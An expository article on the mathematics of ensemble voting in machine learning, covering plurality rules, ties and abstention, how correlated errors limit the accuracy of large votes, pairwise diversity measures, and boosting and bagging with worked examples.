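The error rate therefore falls exponentially as members are added, at a rate set by the most likely wrong label. If the right label has probability 0.4 and two wrong labels have 0.3 each, adding this bound over the wrong labels guarantees 95% accuracy with about 610 members. A normal approximation estimates that about 250 are needed. This is close to the 270 needed in a two-class vote with p = 0.55, where the right label also leads by ten percentage points.

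Voting can work much better when there are many classes, because each wrong label gets few votes. In a ten-class simulation by Aeeneh and colleagues, members were right 37% of the time and chose each wrong label 7% of the time. Voting among about 30 independent members brought the error rate below 1%. When members were right 55% of the time, 15 were enough. With two classes, members that are right 37% of the time would do worse voting together than alone.

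Real errors are less evenly spread. The same researchers trained 1,000 classifiers on separate random subsets of motion-sensor data to recognise ten everyday activities. For one activity, the least accurate classifier chose the right label 33% of the time and one particular wrong label 30% of the time. By the normal approximation, an ensemble would need about 1,900 members like that one to get the activity right 95% of the time, even if their errors were independent. Training on separate data doesn't ensure independence, since all the classifiers may tend to mislabel the same recordings.

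Braha and de Aguiar give lower bounds on plurality accuracy for voters who copy each other. In their model, each voter repeatedly adopts the choice of a randomly chosen other voter, and a few agents never change their choice. Suppose ten agents are fixed, with four supporting the right option and two supporting each of three wrong ones. A voter who listened only to the fixed agents would be right 40% of the time. By their bound, a very large group's plurality is right at least 43.75% of the time, so voting still helps despite the copying, even though members are right less than half the time. If the voters were independent and had the same probabilities, plurality accuracy would approach 100% as the group grew.

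### Votes among randomly built classifiers

VORACE, a method by Cornelio and colleagues, builds decision trees, neural networks and support vector machines (which separate classes by a boundary with a wide margin) with randomly chosen settings, and combines their predictions by vote. They tested it on 23 public datasets with between 2 and 26 classes. The table gives F1 scores averaged over all the datasets except the one with 26 classes.

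| Members | Average member | Best member | Plurality vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.860 | 0.872 | 0.889 |
| 10 | 0.863 | 0.867 | 0.901 |
| 50 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.907 |

The vote beats both the average member and the best one at every ensemble size, but the comparison with the best member is weaker than it looks. The member selected as best leads the average by only 0.002, but the actual best of 50 classifiers with random settings should be well ahead. The researchers' selection method probably missed the member that did best on the test examples. Most of the gain from voting comes with the first ten members, whereas a vote of independent members this accurate would be almost always right.

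On the datasets with more than two classes, again leaving out the largest, 50 members scored 0.941 by plurality and 0.942 by soft vote, which sums the members' class probabilities. Rules that use each member's full ranking of the classes did no better than plurality. In List and Goodin's calculations, by contrast, 51 voters who each pick the right option with probability 0.4 and two others with probability 0.3 each choose correctly 66.6% of the time by plurality and 76.0% by the Borda count, which awards points for every place in a ranking. Those voters' lower rankings are random draws that also favour the right option, so they add information, while the second choices of classifiers that are usually right add less.

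### Ties and abstentions

With more than two classes, an odd number of members no longer rules out ties, which can be very common in small ensembles. In the ten-class example with members that are each 37% accurate, three members choose three different labels on 56% of the examples. Settling these ties at random makes the vote 44.0% accurate, seven points better than a single member, while counting them as errors makes it only 30.9% accurate, six points worse.

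The tie-breaking convention also affects the figures from List and Goodin, who count every tie as a failure. In one example, each of 11 voters has a probability of 0.34 of choosing the correct option and 0.33 of choosing each of the other two. List and Goodin give the vote a 26.8% chance of being correct, which appears worse than a single voter's 34%. Breaking ties at random raises the vote's chance to 35.0%, slightly better than a single voter's.

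Some rules return no answer unless a label reaches a set share of the votes, usually more than half. In the ten-class example with three members, such a rule returns an answer only 44% of the time, but 71% of those answers are right. This is useful if a person can handle the unanswered examples. When the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, three members leave 21.6% of the examples unanswered and are right on 44.9% of the rest.

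Adding members makes this worse if the right label's probability is below the required share. With the same probabilities and 51 members, the right label gets more than half of the votes only about 7% of the time, although it gets more votes than any other label 66.6% of the time. A very large ensemble would almost never answer. Aeeneh and colleagues note that an earlier error bound, which applies only to the rule requiring half of the votes, does not fall as members are added.

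Requiring a minimum share of the votes also doesn't prevent errors when a wrong label exceeds that share. In the example with wolves, dogs and foxes, a large ensemble that requires half of the votes still labels every wolf a dog, because 55% of its members do. Raising the requirement to 60% makes the ensemble abstain on wolves, but it still labels dogs and foxes correctly because 90% of its members do.

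## How dependence between errors changes the result

Condorcet's theorem also assumes that members err independently, which is the hardest of its conditions to meet. Kuncheva and colleagues show how much this matters with an example small enough to enumerate. Three classifiers label the same ten objects, and each is right on exactly six of them. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right 64.8% of the time. But the majority's actual accuracy depends on how the classifiers' correct answers overlap, and they can overlap in many ways.

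If the order of the classifiers doesn't matter, there are 28 possible arrangements. The vote scores more than 64.8% in 12 of them, exactly 60% (the same as one member) in 11, and less than 60% in the other five. The extremes are 90% and 40%:

| | All three right | Exactly two right | Exactly one right | None right | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best arrangement | 0 objects | 9 | 0 | 1 | 90% |
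| Worst arrangement | 4 objects | 0 | 6 | 0 | 40% |

Both rows contain 18 correct votes. In the best arrangement, nine objects get two correct votes each, exactly enough for a majority. In the worst, four objects get three correct votes each, one more than they need, and the other six correct votes go to objects that the majority still gets wrong.

With 100 objects and the same accuracy, there are 36,151 arrangements. The vote is more accurate than it would be with independent errors in 41.3% of them and less accurate than a single member in 31.2%. Kuncheva and colleagues point out that nobody knows which arrangements real classifiers tend to produce, so these percentages do not show how likely each outcome is.

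### The patterns of success and failure

The two extremes generalise to any odd number L of members with equal accuracy p. Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp (2003), in *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, analyse them as a pattern of success and a pattern of failure. Let l = (L − 1)/2, so that the ensemble is right when at least l + 1 members are right.

In the pattern of success, every win has exactly l + 1 right votes and every loss has none. The members cast pL right votes per example on average, and each win uses up l + 1 of them, so the share of wins can't exceed pL/(l + 1). Since l + 1 = (L + 1)/2,

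best accuracy = the smaller of 1 and 2pL/(L + 1)

In the pattern of failure, every win is unanimous and every loss has l right votes. The same argument now applies to wrong votes. There are (1 − p)L of them per example, and each loss uses l + 1, so the vote can lose at most a share (1 − p)L/(l + 1) of the examples. Subtracting this from 1 gives

worst accuracy = (pL − l)/(l + 1)

or zero if that is negative. This is the same limit on the damage as before, written in terms of accuracy. For three members at p = 0.6 the formulas give 0.9 and 0.4, as in the enumeration.

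| Members | p = 0.6: worst | Independent | Best | p = 0.8: worst | Independent | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.0% | 64.8% | 90.0% | 70.0% | 89.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 68.3% | 100% | 66.7% | 94.2% | 100% |
| 9 | 28.0% | 73.3% | 100% | 64.0% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Limit | 20% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Adding members therefore lowers the worst-case accuracy and raises the best-case accuracy. The best case reaches 100% once p is at least ½ + 1/(2L), the same figure as in Boland's condition, because there are then just enough correct votes to give every example a majority. At p = 0.51, the best case reaches 100% with only 51 members, whereas 6,800 independent members reach just 95%. Ruta and Gabrys (2002), in *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, likewise find that a finite number of classifiers can in theory bring the voting error to zero whenever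 their own error rates are below 50%.

Such a perfect ensemble would be very fragile, because its majority on almost every example is a single vote. If 1% of the 51 members' votes flipped at random, the ensemble's accuracy would fall from 100% to about 82%. Ruta and Gabrys test how sensitive these extreme arrangements are to random vote changes and propose more stable ones.

### Unequal members

In 1996 Ofer Matan published corresponding limits for members with different accuracies. Take five classifiers with accuracies of 56%, 58%, 60%, 60% and 62%. Together they cast an average of 2.96 right votes per example. A correct majority needs at least three, so the vote is right on at most 2.96/3 = 98.7% of examples. They also cast an average of 2.04 wrong votes, and a wrong majority needs at least three, so the vote is wrong on at most 2.04/3 = 68% of examples and right on at least 32%. The vote's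 accuracy can fall anywhere between these limits, depending on how the errors overlap. Independent errors would give about 67%.

Dividing the total number of right votes by the number needed to win can overstate the highest possible vote accuracy. In the earlier example of three members with accuracies of 1, 0.28 and 0.28, there are 1.56 right votes per example on average, and a win needs two, which gives a limit of 78%. But the perfect member supplies only one of those two votes, so at least one of the others must also be right. That happens on at most 28% + 28% = 56% of examples, which is the true limit.

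Matan's upper bound covers every such case by leaving out the strongest members. Of the l + 1 right votes behind a win, at least m must come from the l + m weakest members, because there are only l + 1 − m others. The sum of those weakest members' accuracies, divided by m, is therefore an upper limit for each m from 1 to l + 1. The smallest of these limits applies, or 1 if they are all larger. The lower bound is the largest value of

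(sum of the l + m strongest members' accuracies − l)/m

over the same values of m, or zero if all are negative. Some arrangement reaches each bound. For members with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the bounds are 55% and 100%. Whether their vote beats the best member, which it fails to do by more than ten points with independent errors, therefore depends on how the errors overlap.

### Why pairwise measures do not settle the outcome

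To check for dependence, people usually compare members two at a time. Kuncheva and colleagues use Yule's Q statistic, which needs four counts for each pair: the examples that both members get right (a), that both get wrong (d), and that only one or only the other gets right (b and c). Then

Q = (ad − bc)/(ad + bc)

Q ranges from −1 to 1. It is zero on average for independent members, positive for members that tend to be right on the same examples, and negative for members that tend to err on different ones. In the best of the 28 arrangements, each pair has a = b = c = 3 and d = 1, so Q = −0.5. In the worst, each pair has a = 4 and b = c = d = 2, so Q = 0.33.

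Two other arrangements have exactly the same four counts for every pair as the worst one:

| All three right | Exactly two right | Exactly one right | None right | Q for every pair | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 objects | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 80% |
| 3 objects | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 60% |
| 4 objects | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.33 | 40% |

The members are equally accurate in all three arrangements, and any measure based on pairs of members also has the same value in all three. The correlation between two members' errors is 0.17, and the disagreement-error ratio is 1.

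A short calculation shows what the pairs leave out. Adding up the probabilities that members 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3 are both right counts an example with exactly two right members once, and an example with three right members three times. So

accuracy of the vote = P₁₂ + P₁₃ + P₂₃ − 2P₁₂₃

where P₁₂ is the probability that members 1 and 2 are both right, and P₁₂₃ the probability that all three are. The pairs fix the first three terms, which add up to 1.2 in every row of the table. The last term is 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. When the pairwise overlap stays the same, the vote does better if all three members are right together less often.

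An average over pairs can mislead even more. *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) describes three classifiers that are each right on 18 of 30 objects and whose errors are negatively correlated on average, with a mean Q of −0.16. Their vote is right on only 17 objects. Two of the classifiers are mostly right on the same objects (Q = 0.75), while the third tends to be right where those two are wrong, so they outvote it.

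Among all arrangements of 30 objects with three classifiers, each 0.6 accurate, the vote was more accurate than it would be with independent classifiers whenever the average Q was below −0.43.

Q is also more informative when every pair has about the same value. Kuncheva and Whitaker simulated such ensembles with three, five and nine classifiers and member accuracies of 0.6 and 0.7, and found that a lower Q almost always meant a larger gain over the best member. Every ensemble that did worse than its best member had positively related members, but identical members were not the worst case, because their vote repeats the label they share. Members whose errors partly overlap can lose many examples by one vote, as in the pattern of failure.

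The relationship between diversity and the vote's gain weakened when Kuncheva and Whitaker let dependence differ between pairs of classifiers, and it nearly vanished on real data. They trained 14,700 ensembles of three classifiers to tell benign from malignant breast masses, then compared ten measures of diversity with the vote's gain over the best member. No rank correlation was stronger than 0.38. The gains were small, which makes them hard to predict, but the weak correlations are still a good reason not to choose members by a diversity score alone.

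### Correlation that persists as members are added

The patterns above show how errors could overlap in an ensemble of fixed size. A separate question is what happens when more and more members are added whose errors all have the same positive correlation, as Zhu expects of classifiers from a single training procedure.

Let each of k members have error rate e, and let every pair have error correlation ρ. On a random example, a member's error is 1 or 0 and has variance e(1 − e). The wrong-vote share W is the average of k such errors. Its variance includes k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρe(1 − e), all divided by k²:

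variance of W = e(1 − e) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k

If errors are independent, the variance of W is e(1 − e)/k, which shrinks to zero as members are added. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρe(1 − e), so W keeps varying from example to example however many members vote, and it may stay above one half on some examples.

The effective number of votes is the number of independent members whose average would vary as much as W does. Setting the two variances equal gives

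effective number of votes = k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]

which can never exceed 1/ρ. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people interviewed in the same neighbourhood add less information than the same number of people chosen at random.

| Error correlation | 3 members | 9 members | 101 members | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

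Even a small correlation between errors severely limits a large ensemble. At a correlation of 0.05, the first nine members provide 6.4 effective votes, and the next 92 add only about ten more. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured a correlation of about 0.4 among language models, at which nine members provide about two effective votes.

Members can be correlated in this sense even though their errors are independent on each example. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, study the earlier case of one language model that answers the same question many times. Because some questions are harder than others, one wrong answer makes it more likely that the other answers are wrong too. The correlation over all questions equals the variance of the model's accuracy across questions, divided by p(1 − p). In the earlier example, where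 members are right 90% of the time on half of the examples and 40% of the time on the rest, this variance is 0.0625 and p(1 − p) is 0.2275, so the error correlation is 0.27. Variation in difficulty, described earlier as a failure of equal accuracy, therefore also makes errors dependent.

### The ceiling on a very large vote

The variance of W alone doesn't determine how often it exceeds one half. That takes a model of how difficulty varies. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* provides one, the model with a shared and an individual part that served earlier to illustrate competence. Member j's score on a question is

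Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ

where U is the same for all members and ξⱼ is specific to member j. Both follow the standard normal distribution. The member errs when Zⱼ falls below the threshold Φ⁻¹(e). Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so each member errs with probability e. The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the members' scores, called the latent correlation because nobody observes the scores directly.

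*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* derives the error rate of a very large vote in three steps:

1. On a question with a given value of U, the members' errors are independent and all have the same probability, Φ([Φ⁻¹(e) − √ρ × U]/√(1 − ρ)).
2. A very large ensemble loses the question if this probability exceeds one half, which happens when the expression in brackets is positive, that is, when U is below Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ.
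3. U is a standard normal variable, so the share of such questions is

error rate of a very large vote = Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ)

Suppose that each member errs 30% of the time and the latent correlation is 0.4. Since Φ⁻¹(0.3) is −0.524 and √0.4 is 0.632, the vote is wrong on every question where U is below −0.829. That is about 20% of all questions, so the vote's accuracy cannot exceed about 80%. Most of the improvement comes from the first nine members. With this correlation, three members reach 73.9% and nine reach 77.1%, while independent members would reach 78.4% and 90.1%.

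The limit is very sensitive to the correlation, as this table for a member error rate of 30% shows:

| Latent correlation | Error correlation | Largest effective number of votes | Highest accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 17 | 95.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 8.4 | 88.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 79.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 2.5 | 75.1% |

The first two columns differ because reducing a continuous score to right or wrong discards some of the correlation. The formula for the effective number of votes uses the error correlation, while the formula for the ceiling uses the latent correlation. Yu and colleagues warn against confusing the two. For example, putting a measured error correlation of 0.25 into the formula for the ceiling would give an expected error rate of 15% instead of 20%.

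In this model, if the classes are equally common and the members err equally often on both, the majority label is always the more probable one, so no other way of combining the same labels can lower the floor. A lower floor requires more accurate members or less correlated ones. The model is fairly favorable to voting, though, because the floor always lies below e for members better than a coin toss. Correlation therefore reduces the gain from voting but doesn't turn it into a loss.

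Another common model gives almost the same results for small ensembles. It draws each example's accuracy from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) uses it to derive an exact formula for three members with accuracy p and error correlation ρ:

accuracy of the vote = p × [p + ρ(1 − p)] × [3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1)]/(1 + ρ)

A majority vote of three members, each with accuracy p, has accuracy 3p² − 2p³ when their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and p when the members are identical (ρ = 1). If each member is 70% accurate and the error correlation ρ is 0.25, the vote is 73.8% accurate. When the members' accuracy is above one half, the vote's accuracy falls steadily as the correlation rises. When it is below one half, the vote's accuracy rises with the correlation, because the vote amplifies its members' mistakes less. Three members that are each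 40% accurate give a vote that is 35.2% accurate if they are independent, 37.8% at a correlation of 0.25 and 40% if they are identical.

### What the effective number of votes leaves out

The effective number of votes measures how much W varies, which alone gives only a weak guarantee about the vote's error rate. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, that rate is at most v/[v + (½ − e)²], where v is the variance of W and e is the member error rate. If e is 30%, this limit is about 5% with a hundred effective votes and 57% with four.

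Ensembles with the same error correlation can differ widely in accuracy. The three arrangements with equal pairwise counts each have an error correlation of 0.17, and therefore 2.25 effective votes, but their votes are 40%, 60% and 80% accurate. The beta formula would predict 63% for all three.

Large ensembles can differ just as widely. When members are right 90% of the time on half the examples and 40% of the time on the other half, each has an average accuracy of 65%, but a very large vote is right only 50% of the time. If accuracy instead followed a beta distribution across examples, with the same average and the same correlation, a very large vote would be right about 72% of the time. The first vote is worse than a single member and the second is better, even though both ensembles have the same effective number of votes at every size.

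In the same example, growing the ensemble from three members to 101 raises its effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.5 but lowers its accuracy from 66.2% to 51.0%. Bax (2021), in *Selecting a number of voters for a voting ensemble*, studies ensembles that draw a random odd-sized group of their classifiers for each example, and proves that any group size can be the best one, depending on how often each possible number of classifiers is wrong. Bax recommends estimating that distribution and calculating the error rate of each group size from it, since this gives steadier estimates than measuring each error rate directly.

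An average correlation also does not show which members are redundant. Suppose three members have the same accuracy, two of them are identical, and the third is independent of the other two. The average correlation is one third, which gives 1.8 effective votes. But the identical pair always forms a majority, so the vote is exactly as accurate as one member.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula gives a ratio of variances for the members' raw errors only if those errors have equal variances. A member with an accuracy of 0.9 has an error variance of 0.09, and one with an accuracy of 0.6 has an error variance of 0.24, so the effective number for such a mixture does not describe W itself.

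The effective number of votes does not show whether an ensemble beats its best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 language-model judges had about 2.6 effective votes and outperformed each of its judges, while Kohli's panel of nine had a similar 2.2 and did no better than its best judge.

Despite these gaps, correlation and the members' accuracy together can predict ensemble accuracy well. In *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*, Lim and Durrant (2020) model votes as draws from an urn of balls in two colours, for right and wrong. Each ball drawn goes back with extra balls of its colour, so one right vote makes the next more likely. This is the beta model, extended to allow slightly negative correlation. Lim and Durrant set its two parameters from the members' average accuracy and average error correlation on labelled examples. They then predicted the accuracy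 of ensembles of up to 250 linear classifiers or decision trees on other examples, and they report that the model works "ridiculously well".

This result doesn't contradict Kuncheva and Whitaker, who tried to predict the gain from a diversity measure without using the members' accuracy, mostly for ensembles of three classifiers. The urn model's success suggests that difficulty varied fairly smoothly in Lim and Durrant's datasets. The model would fail on the 90%/40% ensemble.

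### Why negative dependence is better than independence, and why it is rare

A vote can be more accurate when its members' errors overlap less often than independent errors would. Two independent members with an error rate of 40% are both wrong on 16% of the objects, and a vote of three fails when at least two members are wrong. In the best of the 28 arrangements, each pair is wrong together on only 10% of the objects, and it is the same object for every pair.

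Negative correlation also reduces the variance of W below its value for independent members, so W stays closer to e. If the variance were zero, every example would have the same share of wrong votes, and any error rate below one half would make the vote perfect. With negative correlation, the effective number of votes can exceed the actual number. For three members with accuracy 0.6, the best arrangement has an error correlation of −0.25 and gives six effective votes. Even this understates the benefit, since the three members score 90% together, while six independent members with the same accuracy score only 68.3%.

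The same formula limits how negative the average correlation can be in a large ensemble. A variance can't be negative, so 1 + (k − 1)ρ must be at least zero, and the average correlation can't be lower than −1/(k − 1). The limit is −0.5 for three members, −0.25 for five and −0.01 for 101. If two members are opposites, a third can't be the opposite of both. Positive correlation has no such limit, because any number of members can make the same mistakes.

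Small negative correlations are also hard to obtain in practice. Suppose all members have the same chance of being right on any given example and err independently on it. Their overall correlation is then the variance of that chance across examples divided by p(1 − p), where p is their average accuracy, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if every example is equally hard. If errors on each example remain independent, the correlation can fall below zero only when members find different examples hard.

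Suppose three members are each weak on a separate third of the examples. Each is right 30% of the time there and 95% of the time elsewhere, an average of 73.3%, and their errors are independent on any given example. Across all examples, the correlation between any two members' errors is −0.24. Every example has two members that are right 95% of the time and one that is right 30% of the time, so the vote is right 93.1% of the time, compared with 82.5% for independent members of the same average accuracy.

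Classifiers that learn the same task from similar data tend to make errors on the same examples, such as a blurred photograph or a mislabelled record that misleads most of them. Kuncheva and Whitaker expect real classifiers to be positively correlated, and Ruta and Gabrys call negative correlation very unlikely in real classification problems.

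## Weak learners, and why boosting is not plain voting

Boosting pushes an ensemble's members to make their errors on different examples by focusing each new member on the earlier members' mistakes. The method grew out of Schapire's proof, in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990), that if one algorithm can always find a rule slightly better than guessing, another can use the first to build a rule as accurate as desired.

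Schapire's proof trains the members in sequence, so it does not show that a large majority vote of whatever weak classifiers are at hand will be accurate. Zhu calls the belief that it does a common misconception. Boosting and simple majority voting are easy to confuse, and Shteingart and colleagues begin their proof of Condorcet's theorem by noting its "striking relationship" with Schapire's result. Schapire's own paper cites a 1988 argument by Michael Kearns against simply running a weak learning algorithm many times and taking the majority vote.

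### What a weak learner must do

A weak learner is a training algorithm, whereas a weak classifier is a single rule. Schapire's definition requires that, for every probability distribution over the examples, the algorithm produce with high probability a rule whose error rate is at most ½ − 1/p, where p is a polynomial in the size of the problem. The rule's advantage over guessing may therefore shrink as the problem grows, but only polynomially.

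Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, use a simpler version with a fixed advantage γ. Give each training example a weight, so that the weights add up to 1, and let a rule's weighted error be the total weight of the examples it gets wrong. The weak-learning assumption is that, for every possible weighting, the algorithm finds a rule with

weighted error ≤ ½ − γ

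This assumption is much stronger than being right more than half the time on the original data. In the earlier spam filter, each member catches 45% of spam and passes 95% of genuine mail, so it is 70% accurate when half the mail is spam. If spam carries 90% of the weight, the same member is right only 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 50% of the time. No single imperfect rule can satisfy the assumption, because all the weight could fall on an example it gets wrong, so the algorithm must return different rules for different weightings.

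### Three rules and three points

Suppose points 1, 2 and 3 on a line have the labels −, + and −. A decision stump, or one-threshold rule, gives one label to everything below a cut-off and the other to everything above it. No stump gets all three points right, but three stumps each get two right.

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | − | + | − | |
| Rule A: always − | − | − | − | 2 |
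| Rule B: + above 1.5 | − | + | + | 2 |
| Rule C: + below 2.5 | + | + | − | 2 |
| Equal vote of A, B and C | − | + | − | 3 |
| Equal vote of A, A and A | − | − | − | 2 |

The vote of A, B and C is a pattern of success, since every point gets exactly two right votes.

The weak-learning assumption holds here with γ = 1/6. Each rule is wrong on one point, so its weighted error is that point's weight. The lightest point weighs at most one third, so the rule that is wrong there has a weighted error at least 1/6 below one half. But an algorithm that minimises ordinary error can return rule A every time it sees the same three points. A vote of a thousand such runs still gets only two points right, even though the algorithm is a weak learner.

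### Why a perfect weighted vote exists

Freund and Schapire explain the existence of a better vote with a game between two players. One picks a rule and the other picks a training example, and the first player loses a point if the rule gets the example wrong. Each player may choose at random, with any probabilities. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that, if both play as well as possible, the expected loss is the same whichever player has to reveal their probabilities first. The argument then takes three steps:

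1. Suppose the example player goes first. The probabilities are a weighting of the examples, so by the weak-learning assumption some rule has a weighted error of at most ½ − γ. The first player can therefore keep the expected loss down to that level.
2. By the minimax theorem, the rule player can do equally well when going first. Some weighting of the rules therefore keeps the expected loss at or below ½ − γ, whichever example the opponent picks.
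3. For each example, that expected loss is the total weight of the rules that get it wrong. Since this is always less than one half, a vote with these weights is right on every training example.

With these weights, the wrong-vote share W is at most ½ − γ on every example. For the three points, equal weights on A, B and C give W = one third on each point.

The converse also holds. If some weighted vote has a wrong-vote share of at most ½ − γ on every example, then under any weighting of the examples the rules' vote-weighted average error is at most ½ − γ, so at least one rule has an error that low. The weak-learning assumption therefore holds exactly when such a vote exists.

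This makes it easy to find cases where the assumption fails. Suppose an example is positive when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is "yes". If all four combinations have equal weight, every rule that looks at one feature gets exactly two of them right, so no weighted vote of such rules can get all four right. The assumption also fails if two identical examples have opposite labels, for example because someone mislabeled a record. With half the weight on each, every rule has an error of exactly one half.

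### Schapire's vote of three

The minimax theorem doesn't say how to find the members. Schapire's earlier proof does, with a vote of three:

1. Train the first member on the original examples.
2. Reweight the examples so that the first member is right exactly half of the time, and train the second member on them.
3. Train the third member only on examples where the first two disagree.

If each member has an error rate of α on the examples used to train it, the vote's error rate on the original examples is 3α² − 2α³. Three independent members would give the same formula, but this result does not assume independence.

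To see why, split the second member's error α into a part x, on examples that the first member also gets wrong, and a part y, on examples that the first member gets right. The first member's mistakes are a share α of the original examples but carry half of the weight in step 2, so a weight of x there corresponds to a share 2αx of the original examples. Likewise, y corresponds to a share 2(1 − α)y. On the original examples, then:

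- both members are wrong with probability 2αx
- they disagree with probability α(1 − 2x) + 2(1 − α)y

The vote is wrong whenever both are wrong, and on a share α of their disagreements, because the third member decides those. Adding the two gives

2αx + α[α(1 − 2x) + 2(1 − α)y] = α² + 2α(1 − α)(x + y)

Since x + y = α, this equals 3α² − 2α³, however the second member's mistakes overlap with the first's.

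An error rate of 40% becomes 35.2%. The improved procedure can then replace the weak learner in all three steps, and repeating this replacement reduces the error to 28.4%, 19.7%, 10.1% and 2.8%. Five levels take up to 3⁵ = 243 weak rules.

### AdaBoost, step by step

AdaBoost, short for adaptive boosting, replaced this nested construction with a single weighted vote. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, present a procedure equivalent to this one for two classes:

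1. Give every training example the same weight.
2. Train a member on the weighted examples and calculate its weighted error ε.
3. Give the member a vote of weight α = ½ ln[(1 − ε)/ε].
4. Multiply the weight of each example that the member got wrong by e^α and that of each example it got right by e^(−α). Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of rounds, and return the label with the larger total vote weight.

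Freund and Schapire leave out the factor ½ in the vote weight. This doubles every vote, so the result is the same.

On the three points, AdaBoost finds the right vote in three rounds, if it settles ties between equally good rules in alphabetical order.

| Round | Weights of points 1, 2 and 3 | Rule | Weighted error | Vote weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | A | 1/3 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | B | 1/4 | 0.55 |
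| 3 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | C | 1/6 | 0.80 |

No rule outweighs the other two together, so the vote is the same as an equal one and gets every point right.

The vote weight has the same log-odds form as the best weights for independent members, so it is also zero at an error of one half and negative above that. But ε is the error on the reweighted examples, so rule C has a larger vote than rule A, although both classify two of the three original points correctly.

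After step 4, the member just added always has a weighted error of exactly one half. For example, rule A is wrong only on point 2, which carries half of the weight after round 1. Choosing rule A again in round 2 would give it a vote of zero, so an immediate copy adds nothing in AdaBoost, whereas a plain vote counts it in full.

Freund and Schapire prove that the vote's error rate on the training examples is at most the product of 2√[ε(1 − ε)] over all rounds. If every member's weighted error is at most ½ − γ, then after T rounds this product is at most

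(1 − 4γ²) raised to the power T/2

With p = ½ + γ, this becomes [4p(1 − p)] raised to the power T/2, the exponential bound given earlier for T independent members with accuracy p. AdaBoost therefore has the same guarantee on its training examples as Condorcet's independent voters, without assuming independence. With γ = 0.1 and 1,000 training examples, about 340 members guarantee no training errors, because the bound is then below one error in 1,000.

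Reweighting the examples matters more than weighting the votes. Freund and Schapire also analyse a version that reweights by a fixed factor and gives every member an equal vote. It also classifies every training example correctly, but the guarantee requires about four times as many rounds, and choosing the factor requires knowing γ in advance.

None of this guarantees accuracy on new examples. Freund and Schapire suggest setting aside some labelled examples and choosing the number of rounds that gives the lowest error on them. *Boosting the margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1997) reports that, in practice, the error on new examples usually doesn't rise even when the ensemble becomes very large.

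### Boosting with more than two classes

With ten classes, a rule that is right 20% of the time is twice as accurate as a random guess, but the two-class formula would give it a negative vote. SAMME, a multi-class version of AdaBoost that Zhu, Zou and colleagues published in 2009, adds a term for the number of classes K. As set out on the page *AdaBoost Multiclass Classifier*, the vote weight is

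α = ln[(1 − ε)/ε] + ln(K − 1)

This weight is zero when the member's weighted accuracy is 1/K, and positive above that. The rule that is right 20% of the time gets a weight of −1.39 + 2.20 = 0.81. With two classes the extra term is zero, and the formula reduces to AdaBoost's.

However, having a rule with accuracy above 1/K on every weighting of the examples does not guarantee a perfect vote. Suppose there are three examples, a cat, a dog and a fox, and two rules. Both rules label the cat correctly, but one labels the other two animals "dog" and the other labels them "fox". On any weighting of the examples, at least one rule has an accuracy of one half or more, above one third. But each rule gives the dog and the fox the same label, so every weighted vote does too, and gets at least one of them wrong.

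Cho and Libgober (2021), in *Iterative Weak Learnability and Multi-Class AdaBoost*, close this gap by requiring the weak-learning condition to hold for every subset of at least two labels. If dogs and foxes are the only labels and have equal weight, each of the rules is right half of the time. A random guess does as well, so the rules fail the stricter condition.

### Bagging, and when resampling helps

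Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is much closer to a plain vote. It trains each member on examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the original training set, then counts the members' votes equally. A resample the same size as the original contains about 63% of the original examples, some of them more than once.

Breiman (1998) describes in *Arcing Classifiers* how combining several versions of an unstable classifier, such as a tree or neural network, reduces its error. A learning algorithm is unstable if small changes in its training data can produce a very different classifier. The members then make some different mistakes, which the vote can correct. A stable algorithm returns nearly the same classifier each time, so the vote can correct little.

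The three points show the difference. Suppose the training set has 100 examples at point 1, 60 at point 2 and 100 at point 3, with the same labels as before. The best stump is rule A, which is wrong only on the 60 examples at point 2. In about 999 of 1,000 resamples, point 2 still has the fewest examples, so nearly every bagged stump is rule A. The vote gets 200 of the 260 examples right, or 77%, the same as a single stump. AdaBoost gives point 2 half of the weight after the first round, then adds rules B and C, and gets all 260 right.

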